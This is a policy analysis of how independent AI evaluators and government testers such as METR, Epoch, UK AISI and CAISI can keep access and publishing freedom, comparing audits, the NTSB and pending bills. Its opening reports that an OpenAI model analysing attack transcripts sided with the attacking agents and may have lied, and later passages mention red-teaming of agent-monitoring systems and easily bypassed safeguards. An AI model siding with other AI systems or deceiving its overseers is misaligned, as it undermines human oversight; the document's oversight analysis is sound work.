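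METR still could not question the main model involved, which OpenAI had also closed to its own researchers, or retrieve data directly from OpenAI's systems. There were far too many transcripts for three people to read, so they gave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. About 5% of the attacking agents were copies of the same model. METR found that it often took the attackers' side uncritically, and could not rule out that it had lied. A competitor's model would have been more independent, but OpenAI would have been very unlikely to let METR share confidential transcripts with it.

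The private version of METR's report quoted the agents' raw reasoning more than 100 times. OpenAI allowed 30 verbatim quotations in the public version, so METR paraphrased others and marked them as paraphrases. OpenAI also removed some context on how the main model had been trained and used, and METR marked that cut too. METR wrote that, apart from the cuts it had noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions. Marked cuts are better than unmarked ones because readers at least know what kind of information is missing.

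METR also changed the report's "structure, emphasis, clarity, and tone" in response to OpenAI's comments. It acknowledged that its judgement during drafting and editing had been affected by worry that a report could discourage companies from inviting investigators after the next accident, but it stood by its conclusions. A reader commenting on a copy of the report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior*, blamed OpenAI for demanding such restrictive terms and then taking credit for an independent investigation. The reader wanted investigators to have the same kind of access as US air-crash investigators. OpenAI deserves some credit for opening a live investigation to outsiders when no law required it, but the excluded questions were the ones most likely to show fault by its managers.

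### A paid evaluator

OpenAI paid Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress, to create FrontierMath, a collection of about 300 very hard mathematics problems. Epoch presented the collection in November 2024 without saying that OpenAI had funded it, because its contract barred disclosure until around the time OpenAI announced its o3 model that December. Some of the mathematicians who had written problems learned of OpenAI's role only then. OpenAI had access to most of the problems and solutions, and had promised only verbally not to train models on them. Epoch apologised and said it should have negotiated harder for the right to tell its contributors.

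OpenAI announced that o3 had solved about 25% of the problems. Epoch tested the version that went on sale in April 2025 and found that it solved about 10%. The lower score does not show that OpenAI's figure was false, because OpenAI had used more computing power and an earlier version of the model. Epoch published its result even though doing so embarrassed OpenAI, its client.

The secrecy clause was more clearly harmful than the payment. Readers can allow for a conflict of interest if they know about it, and between November and December they did not know about this one. Epoch had an advantage over METR when it published the 10% figure, because it was testing a product anyone could buy and needed nobody's permission. METR took no fee for its GPT-5 report but had to submit it for approval. An evaluator can therefore take no money from a company and still depend on it for access and the right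 to publish.

### A minimum standard for evaluators

Evaluators could resist bad terms more easily if they all refused them. Several have joined a network called the AI Evaluator Forum. Transluce's launch announcement, *AI Evaluator Forum*, lists speakers from METR, the research institute RAND and SecureBio, which studies biological risks. In December 2025 the forum published AEF-1, a standard for independence, access and transparency. The standard's full title, as cited in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, describes these as "minimum operating conditions" for independent evaluations.

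SecureBio, which follows the standard, withholds companies' protected intellectual property and details that could help someone cause harm, but developers have "no authority to redact our results to conceal performance or unfavorable findings". If SecureBio removes anything, it states whether the removal materially affects its conclusions.

The standard is voluntary, so a developer that dislikes it can hire an evaluator that has not adopted it. Outsiders also can't easily check whether an evaluator follows the standard. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) applied AEF-1 to 12 evaluation projects but had to judge access and independence from outward signs, because the contracts were not public. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires companies that sign it to have qualified independent evaluators test their models, but in June 2026 the European Commission's *Call for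 participants* (2026) was still asking experts what independence should require.

### Safe harbours for testing without permission

Researchers can test a released model through an ordinary account, without special access from the company, but a good safety test looks a lot like misuse. Someone who sends 100 requests for help with hacking, to count how many the model answers, could lose the account before finishing. Companies' terms of service often forbid such requests, and a cautious university lawyer might also worry about laws against unauthorised access to computers.

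In March 2024 Shayne Longpre, Sayash Kapoor and other researchers proposed two kinds of "safe harbour" for good-faith testing. Under the legal kind, a company would promise not to sue researchers who followed set rules, such as reporting a flaw before publishing it. Under the technical kind, it would not close their accounts, and an independent body such as a university could help decide who qualified. More than 350 people signed an open letter supporting the proposal. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* reports that the Stanford, MIT and Princeton workshop later called for legal protection too.

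Existing American rules give outside evaluators some protection. Since 2022 the Justice Department has told prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research. But that policy does not stop a company from suing researchers or closing their accounts, and a test for racial bias may not count as security research.

A criminal could also claim to be a researcher. The proposals address this by setting conditions on conduct, and a company could still refuse the most dangerous requests from anyone it had not vetted. The larger limitation is that a safe harbour covers only what a customer can see. It would mainly help researchers whom no company wants to invite, and it would not have given METR the transcripts from OpenAI's internal agents or access to any company's unreleased models.

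### Embedded evaluators and the White House accord

In September 2026, two months after the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give independent evaluators a permanent place inside the company. Altman then promised evaluators at OpenAI access similar to that of employees. Banks, nuclear plants and meat producers have long had inspectors on site, but AI companies had tried this only twice, and briefly. The first time, in March 2026, one METR researcher spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring its own agents and found several previously unknown weaknesses. The second was the Hugging Face investigation.

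An evaluator who works in the company's offices can follow up a strange result the same day and may hear about problems that nobody would put in writing. Companies worry that the evaluator will also see trade secrets unrelated to the review, or evidence that could be used in a lawsuit. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* suggests supervised access, background checks and a waiting period before evaluators can work for a competitor. Evaluators who work alongside staff every day may also become reluctant to embarrass them, and a waiting period does little to prevent that.

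Anthropic pledged an ongoing arrangement, but the companies' pledges did not settle who would choose the evaluators, what they could publish or what would happen if a company rejected their advice. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* proposes answers to some of these questions. Evaluators would publish a detailed report at least every three months and keep editorial control, while the company could remove only narrowly defined sensitive information. A company that denied evaluators access to something would have to explain why to them. Serious unresolved concerns would go to the board or a similar body. The AI Evaluator Forum has also endorsed embedded assessments and set out minimum conditions for them.

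Some work has followed the pledges, though it is hard to attribute it to them. On 22 September, METR published a report on Claude Opus 5.5, prepared with Anthropic's cooperation. METR also lists a second risk assessment exercise for August to October 2026, but it had planned to repeat the pilot well before Amodei made his promise. In November, AP reported that Anthropic and OpenAI could still limit evaluators' access and choose to go without their evaluations.

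The White House accord is broader but no easier to enforce. On 29 September President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary agreement under which each company would have internal controls, an outside auditor and a dedicated board committee. Trump called it morally binding, but nobody can enforce it in court. Press accounts do not specify who would pick the auditors, what standard they would apply or whether the public would see their reports. A company could meet the terms as described by hiring an auditor who checked only that it had a safety policy. According to AP, the administration had still not explained by November how it would monitor the companies.

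### Audits under Illinois and California law

Illinois has gone further and made audits compulsory. Its SB 315 requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework that describes, among other things, how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. They must also "annually retain a third party to perform an independent audit of compliance" with the section of the law that sets out these duties.

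But checking compliance is narrower than checking safety. Suppose a company's framework promises to test whether its model helps with hacking but sets no maximum failure rate. An auditor could find that the company ran the test, recorded 30 failures in 100 attempts and complied fully. An evaluator such as METR would also ask whether 30 was too many. And because the company hires the auditor, it can presumably choose one that asks fewer questions and replace it the next year.

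California lawmakers removed an annual audit requirement from SB 53 before passing it. Two other California bills from 2025 deal with the auditors themselves. One of them, SB 813, would as introduced let the state attorney general approve private bodies to certify developers' safety practices. Certification would be voluntary, but it would give developers a defence against some lawsuits over harm their models caused. The attorney general could withdraw approval from a lax certifier, but certifiers would compete for developers who wanted that defence, and a lax one would attract more of them unless the attorney general noticed.

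AB 1405 would require AI auditors to enrol with a state agency before carrying out audits that state law requires, and would let people report auditors' misconduct to the agency. The bill would not itself require any developer to have an audit. A public register could expose an auditor with a bad record, but it would not change who hires the auditor.

### When the audited company pays

Financial auditing has had this conflict for much longer. A listed company must have an accountant check its books, but it pays the accountant and can hire a different one. In 2000 the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and $27 million for other services. Enron collapsed the next year, after Andersen approved accounts that hid large debts.

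Congress responded in 2002 without changing who pays. Independent directors, instead of managers, now hire the auditor. The law bars auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit and requires the partner in charge to change every five years. It also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects auditors' work and can punish them. In 2023 its inspectors found that auditors had not gathered enough evidence for their opinion in 46% of the audits reviewed. The inspectors often choose riskier audits, so the rate for all audits is probably lower, but the figure suggests that inspection is needed as well as rules about hiring.

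*GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce* (2024) proposed a similar check for general-purpose AI in Europe. A taskforce would approve evaluators, periodically review their fitness, and audit their methods and results. Neither the September pledges nor the White House accord, as reported, provides for anyone to inspect the evaluators.

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, published in 2013 by Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan, tested what happens when factories stop choosing and paying their pollution auditors. Some factories kept the usual system. For the others, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their measurements. The assigned auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories they audited cut their pollution. The experiment shows that auditors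 can become far more honest under different terms, but not how much of the change came from the payment alone, because the researchers changed several things together.

Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* recommends a different model, the German inspection organisations known as TÜV, which began by inspecting steam boilers in the nineteenth century. It argues for creating trusted inspectors before a disaster makes them necessary. TÜV's long record suggests that private inspectors can earn public trust. But in 2018 TÜV SÜD's Brazilian subsidiary certified that a dam owned by the mining company Vale was stable. The dam collapsed in January 2019, killing about 270 people. Prosecutors accused the two companies of colluding to hide the danger, and TÜV SÜD has denied legal responsibility.

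The Gujarat arrangement would be harder to copy in AI, because few organisations can test the most advanced models and random assignment would sometimes send a biological-weapons specialist to examine software security. Central payment would be easier to arrange, but METR's experience suggests it would solve only part of the problem. METR took no fee from OpenAI but still worried that, after a harsh report, it or the next evaluator might not be invited. Gujarat's factories could not deny their auditors access in this way, because the law required them to let the auditors in.

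## Designs for an independent government evaluator

A law that made AI companies admit government testers would solve only part of CAISI's problem, because the government itself told CAISI to stop publishing in 2026. Some older public bodies have better protection. American accident investigators can demand evidence from a company and publish what they find without a cabinet secretary's approval. Federal statisticians work inside ordinary departments but release their figures on dates they announce long in advance. Britain's AI Security Institute has no statute, yet it publishes more about American models than CAISI does.

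### Accident investigators with no power to regulate

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates every civil aviation accident in the United States, and major accidents on railways, roads, waterways and pipelines. Congress originally put it inside the Department of Transportation, along with the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which approves aircraft designs. In 1972 a cargo door blew off a DC-10 over Ontario, and the board recommended changes to the door's lock. The FAA left the repair to a voluntary arrangement with the manufacturer. In March 1974 the same kind of door failed on another DC-10 near Paris, killing 346 people. Congress made the board a separate agency in the Independent Safety Board Act of 1974, reasoning that no agency could properly do such work unless it was "totally separate and independent" of other departments.

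The president nominates the five members of the National Transportation Safety Board, and the Senate confirms them for five-year terms. No more than three can belong to one party, and the president may remove a member only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. The board can subpoena evidence and must publish its reports. It cannot order changes, but the transportation secretary must respond to each of its recommendations in writing within 90 days, and the responses are public.

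The board's law also protects its testimony to Congress. When the board sends the White House a draft, it must send Congress a copy at the same time, and no official may require the board to get the text approved first. James Hansen and Thomas Karl had no such protection when OMB changed their testimony on climate change. The law also lets the board publish a company's trade secrets to protect health and safety. The board must first give the company notice and a chance to comment, but the company cannot veto publication.

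Manufacturers supply technical experts to the National Transportation Safety Board's investigations because they know their products best, but they do not control what information is released. In June 2024, Boeing talked to reporters about the investigation of a panel that had blown off one of its 737s, and the board cut off the company's access to the information that investigators were producing. After the Hugging Face attack, by contrast, OpenAI decided what METR could publish, even though OpenAI was the company under investigation.

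The NTSB is a poor template in some ways. It usually takes one to two years to finish a report, and an AI model may be off the market by then. It mostly investigates after people have died, whereas CAISI tries to find dangers before a model's release. Its members' protection from removal is also in doubt after *Trump v. Slaughter*, and President Trump had already dismissed Alvin Brown, the vice-chair, in May 2025. The board does not regulate, which helps its members' case for protection, but it does hear pilots' appeals against FAA penalties, which a court might treat as executive power. An evaluator that only tested and reported would have a better case.

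### Statistics released by the calendar

The Bureau of Labor Statistics is part of the Labor Department, and its commissioner has no removal protection, so it relies mainly on a fixed release schedule for its independence. A 1985 OMB directive requires agencies to announce the release dates of major economic indicators in advance. The president may see the figures shortly before release, but only after the agency has finished them. Other officials may not comment publicly until an hour after the release. Britain's Office for National Statistics went further in 2017 and stopped giving ministers its figures early.

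Findings published on a regular schedule are hard to suppress. In 1971 the Nixon administration ended the Bureau of Labor Statistics' monthly press briefings after a senior statistician described a fall in unemployment less enthusiastically than the labour secretary had. The bureau still published the figures every month, and Senator William Proxmire began inviting its officials to explain them at public hearings. When Trump dismissed the labour statistics commissioner over weak figures in August 2025, the figures had already been published.

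The rules do not stop every abuse. On the morning of 1 June 2018, Trump, who had already seen the jobs figures, tweeted that he was looking forward to them, and traders took this as a hint of good news. But he had no opportunity to change the numbers. The calendar also made it obvious when a government shutdown caused the bureau to miss its release dates in autumn 2025. The bureau never produced an unemployment rate for October.

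An AI evaluator could be required to publish its results within a fixed number of days after each test ends. It could not set publication dates a year ahead, because companies release models when they like. CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.2 nine days after finishing it, so a limit of 30 days would be practical, at least for models already released. For an unreleased model, the 30 days could start at its release. The evaluator would also have to register each test before starting it, or an official could avoid the deadline by never declaring the test finished.

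### What UK AISI does without a statute

*Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, a British government policy paper from November 2023, said the institute would test advanced AI systems, do basic safety research, and share information with other governments, companies and the public, but would not be a regulator. The institute belongs to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, so ministers can change its work without asking Parliament.

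Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, renamed Britain's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025. He said it would focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, rather than on bias or freedom of speech. A new team would study criminal misuse with the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry. Despite the new name, the institute still studied how people might lose control of AI systems, and that July it launched a £15 million fund for research on making AI systems behave as their developers intend.

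On the day of the renaming, Kyle's department announced an agreement with Anthropic to explore using the company's AI in public services. A ministry that hopes to use a company's products has a reason to dislike harsh tests of them. The US Commerce Department has a similar reason because it promotes American AI. Kyle said in November 2024 that he would legislate to put the institute at arm's length from ministers, but the institute still has no statutory basis.

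UK AISI keeps many details of its tests secret so that developers cannot prepare for them, and it leaves company secrets and security-sensitive material out of its results. In May 2024 it published tests of five models, identified only by colour. The safeguards of all five were easy to bypass, but readers could not tell which companies had made them. By 2026 the institute was naming models such as GPT-6 Astra. Some of its other findings appear only in the companies' system cards, where the company chooses the wording. The institute also depends on companies giving it access voluntarily. Politico reported in April 2024 that most of the leading companies had not yet let it test their models before release.

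Funding is one of UK AISI's clearest advantages over CAISI, though press comparisons differ. Transformer wrote in July 2026 that UK AISI had almost six times CAISI's funding, while an AP article that ABC News (2026) carried in November put CAISI's budget at about one-eighth of UK AISI's. The two counted CAISI's funding differently. AP used CAISI's annual $10 million, which implies about $80 million for UK AISI. Transformer added half of a two-year, $10 million loan from a federal fund for modernising government technology, which gives CAISI about $15 million this year and implies just under $90 million for UK AISI. The one-eighth figure better reflects the money CAISI can rely on, because the loan will run out.

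According to Transformer, UK AISI also has more than three times as many staff as CAISI, which probably helps explain why it publishes more. But money does not explain why CAISI stopped publishing. Its regular funding had been the same for three years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*, and it stopped only after the White House reportedly told it to.

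### What H.R. 9363 would put into law

On 18 June 2026, nine days after The Wall Street Journal reported the halt, Representative Jay Obernolte introduced a bill to make CAISI permanent. The bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (H.R. 9363, 2026), has sponsors from both parties. The House Science Committee approved it unanimously a week later, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

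The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026) would require the Commerce Department to establish a "Center for AI Security and Innovation" within NIST. The centre would evaluate American models and those from adversary countries, and make voluntary testing agreements with companies. It could also share information with similar institutes in friendly countries, but it would have no power to regulate.

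Under the bill, the director "may" release an evaluation "as the Director determines appropriate", but does not have to. Any publication would go through NIST's internal review only as far as the director finds practicable and appropriate. The commerce secretary, acting through the head of NIST, would appoint the director, who would have no fixed term and no removal protection. If the bill had been law in June 2026, the White House could still have asked for a halt. The director could lawfully have agreed, and the secretary could have replaced a director who refused.

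The bill might even make it harder to publish findings about American models. Information that a company gives the centre would be exempt from freedom of information requests, and the centre could not make it public without the company's consent. These restrictions clearly cover a company's answers about how it trained a model. It is less clear whether they cover a failure rate that government testers measured themselves, but a company could argue that the result depended on access it had provided. The centre would not need consent to test a downloadable Chinese model, so it could publish that model's weaknesses freely, but it might have to negotiate with the company before publishing an American model's weaknesses.

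No government could use the information to regulate the company either. Companies would be less willing to volunteer for tests that could lead to penalties, but under this restriction officials might learn of a danger from a company's own disclosure and be unable to use that evidence to restrict the model. A rule like the NTSB's would protect ordinary trade secrets while allowing publication when safety required it.

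The bill would authorise $20 million a year for fiscal years 2027 to 2032, double the present amount, but Congress would still have to appropriate the money each year. The whole section would expire five years after enactment. If the bill became law in December 2026, the centre would lose its legal basis in December 2031, less than three months into the last fiscal year the bill covers. A director who wanted the law renewed would have a reason to avoid offending Congress.

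Obernolte called $20 million "insufficient" and offered, then withdrew, an amendment to raise it to $100 million. Transformer attributed the $20 million figure to a House rule that limits how much new bills can authorise. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, agreed in July that CAISI needed more resources, because private companies can easily outbid it for testers. The bill would let the secretary hire up to 15 experts at salaries as high as the vice president's. This would help, but leading AI companies can pay far more.

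The bill would also allow the commerce secretary to study whether to move the centre out of NIST, but only to another part of the Commerce Department. Transformer described the bill as calling for this study, but the text doesn't require it. Some lawmakers had discussed moving CAISI to the departments of Energy, War or State, because the Commerce Department's mission to promote economic growth can conflict with safety.

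H.R. 9363 had not reached the House floor by mid-September, according to Saxena. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won control of both chambers in the November elections. If Congress does not pass the bill before its term ends in early January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

### Other bills before Congress

Obernolte and Representative Lori Trahan had proposed a much bigger role for CAISI in June. Their draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), would move CAISI out of NIST and have it run a system of private auditors, according to the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI). The draft would also let the commerce secretary appoint the director. FedScoop reported that it would authorise $100 million a year for three years.

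These auditors would assess whether a company's precautions were adequate, as well as whether it had followed the law. That is better than the Illinois rule, under which auditors check only compliance. CAISI would analyse the auditors' reports, which would give the government evidence that does not depend on a company's goodwill. But if CAISI approved a careless auditor who missed a dangerous model, it would have to investigate a failure that was partly its own. Congress separated the NTSB from the Department of Transportation to avoid that kind of conflict. Combining the roles can work, as it does at the federal highway safety agency, which crash-tests cars, publishes the data and sets standards. However, that agency can buy the cars it tests from a dealer, while CAISI needs the company's help to test an unreleased model.

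In July, Obernolte and Trahan moved the audit system into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that the bill does not mention CAISI. The bill gives the work to a new under secretary appointed by the commerce secretary, but authorises no money for the office. The under secretary would write rules on auditors' conflicts of interest and funding, which could reduce the problem of companies choosing lenient auditors. But the same official would also advise the secretary on emergency orders to suspend models, so the job would be much closer to a regulator's than to an independent tester's. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that Trahan was reworking the bill and might proceed without Obernolte.

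Two senators from each party introduced the Future of AI Innovation Act in February 2026. According to MeriTalk, it would write CAISI into law, have NIST develop teams to attack and defend AI systems, and make it easier to hire technical experts. A similar bill got through committee in 2024 but never became law. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) notes that under the 2026 Senate bill, too, the commerce secretary would appoint CAISI's director.

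The ROOT CAUSE Act, which Republican Morgan Luttrell introduced in the House in November with Democratic support, is closest to the NTSB model. It would create a National Cyber and AI Investigations Board to find the causes of major cyber incidents, including those involving AI. ExecutiveGov reports that the board could not regulate, and that nobody would face civil or criminal liability because of its findings. That protection should make witnesses more candid. A comparable rule keeps the NTSB's reports out of lawsuits for damages.

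The new board would be part of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps defend federal networks. If that agency had missed a warning, the board would have to criticise the agency it belongs to. A majority of the board would also have to vote to open each investigation, so members could avoid an awkward case by voting against it. Published selection criteria would make such a refusal easier to challenge.

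The board could have examined whether OpenAI's safeguards failed before the Hugging Face attack, a question OpenAI and METR had agreed to leave out of METR's investigation. Its ability to find out would depend largely on whether it could compel a company to produce records. Creating it by statute would at least make it harder to abolish than the Cyber Safety Review Board, which President Biden created by executive order. The review board severely criticized Microsoft's security in a 2024 report, and the Trump administration dismissed its members in January 2025, during another investigation.

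Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer announced another bill on 19 November. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), Maloy promised "an outside set of eyes" on companies' work. The announcement does not explain how the reviewers would stay independent of the companies or the administration.

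### Which safeguards would have protected CAISI

The table shows whether each safeguard alone would probably have prevented four of CAISI's setbacks in 2026, assuming the press accounts of the White House's role are accurate.

| Safeguard | Burns's removal as director | Deleted testing announcement | Halt to assessments | Informal reporting to the White House |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statute establishing CAISI | No | No | No | No |
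| Removal protection for the director | Probably | No | Possibly | Possibly |
| Duty to publish by a deadline | No | No | Probably | No |
| Secure funding | No | No | No | No |
| Legal right to test models | No | No | No | No |
| Second publisher | No | In part | In part | No |

A statute could require Congress to approve a formal transfer of CAISI to the White House, but that requirement would do little to stop officials at the Commerce Department from taking informal instructions from outside it.

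Collin Burns could have refused to resign if the law had required a stated cause for his removal. A protected director could also have refused to stop publishing, although the Commerce Department would still have controlled the website. It is uncertain whether courts would uphold this protection, but they may be more likely to do so for CAISI's director than for an NTSB member. In 1886 the Supreme Court allowed Congress to limit the dismissal of lower-ranking officers appointed by department heads, and *Slaughter* left open whether such officers can be protected. If Congress wanted to protect the director, it might therefore do better to leave the appointment with the commerce secretary than to give it to the president.

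A duty to publish is most relevant to the halt, because with one in place, officials would have had to break the law or use an exception to withhold a finished report. The duty would also have to be enforced. The lawsuit that forced the Bush administration to produce its overdue climate assessment took about nine months, long enough for several new AI models to come out. The law could get faster results by requiring CAISI to send Congress a list of late reports, with the name of the official who withheld each one and the reason. Under a security exception, that official could remove dangerous details, but the decision would expire after 90 days unless the official renewed it in writing.

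Money and access rights would affect how much CAISI had available to publish, but they would not have prevented any of the four events. With an access right, though, the deleted announcement would have mattered less, because Google, Microsoft and xAI would have had to provide their models whether or not the announcement stayed online.

UK AISI gave some protection as a second publisher, since it kept its Microsoft announcement online and continued to report on American models. H.R. 9363 would expressly allow UK AISI and CAISI to share information. But UK AISI could not publish CAISI's classified work, and a British government that wanted better relations with Washington might agree to keep a joint report private.

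### Independence, influence and democratic control

Officials may ignore an evaluator they cannot direct, but CAISI had little influence over the restrictions on Anthropic's models even though its parent department imposed them. H.R. 9363 would include CAISI's director in any White House process on AI policy and allow CAISI to send assessments straight to the National Security Council. This is a better remedy than moving CAISI's leaders to the White House.

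The NTSB also shows that a separate agency can be influential. After a passenger jet and an army helicopter collided near Washington in January 2025, killing 67 people, the board issued an urgent recommendation in March to keep helicopters off part of a nearby route when planes were using certain runways. The FAA closed that part of the route within days. The board had no power to order this, but its investigators' expertise and reputation made refusal difficult. CAISI could not expect the same deference until outsiders had seen more of its work.

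Protecting the director also raises a democratic objection, which the majority in *Slaughter* would probably share. Voters choose a president to run the government, but they cannot vote out a protected director. A published test result doesn't bind anyone, but it can drive away a company's customers or increase pressure for a ban. If the director were careless or favoured a former employer, the result might do damage before anyone corrected it.

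That is a good reason to limit the director's independence to findings and their release. The president and Congress could still set CAISI's priorities and budget and decide what to do about a dangerous model. A fixed term would let each administration choose a new director, and a rule against working on a former employer's products would have dealt with a reasonable worry about Burns. Companies could have a few days to point out errors and add a reply to the report. Elected officials would lose only the power to withhold unwelcome results from voters, who may need those results to judge how well the officials are handling AI.

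Obernolte wants to codify CAISI mainly for continuity. In January he called it "unhealthy" for every new administration to create a new agency, according to MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI*. A statute would make CAISI harder to close and might attract staff who want a secure job. But CAISI survived the 2025 change of president without a statute, and the Office of Technology Assessment has had no money since 1995 despite having had one since the 1970s. To prevent another halt to publication, Congress would need to change "may" in H.R. 9363 to "shall" and add a deadline and a narrow security exception. It would also have to remove the companies' veto over information they provide, or a company could still block some of the most important findings about its own models.
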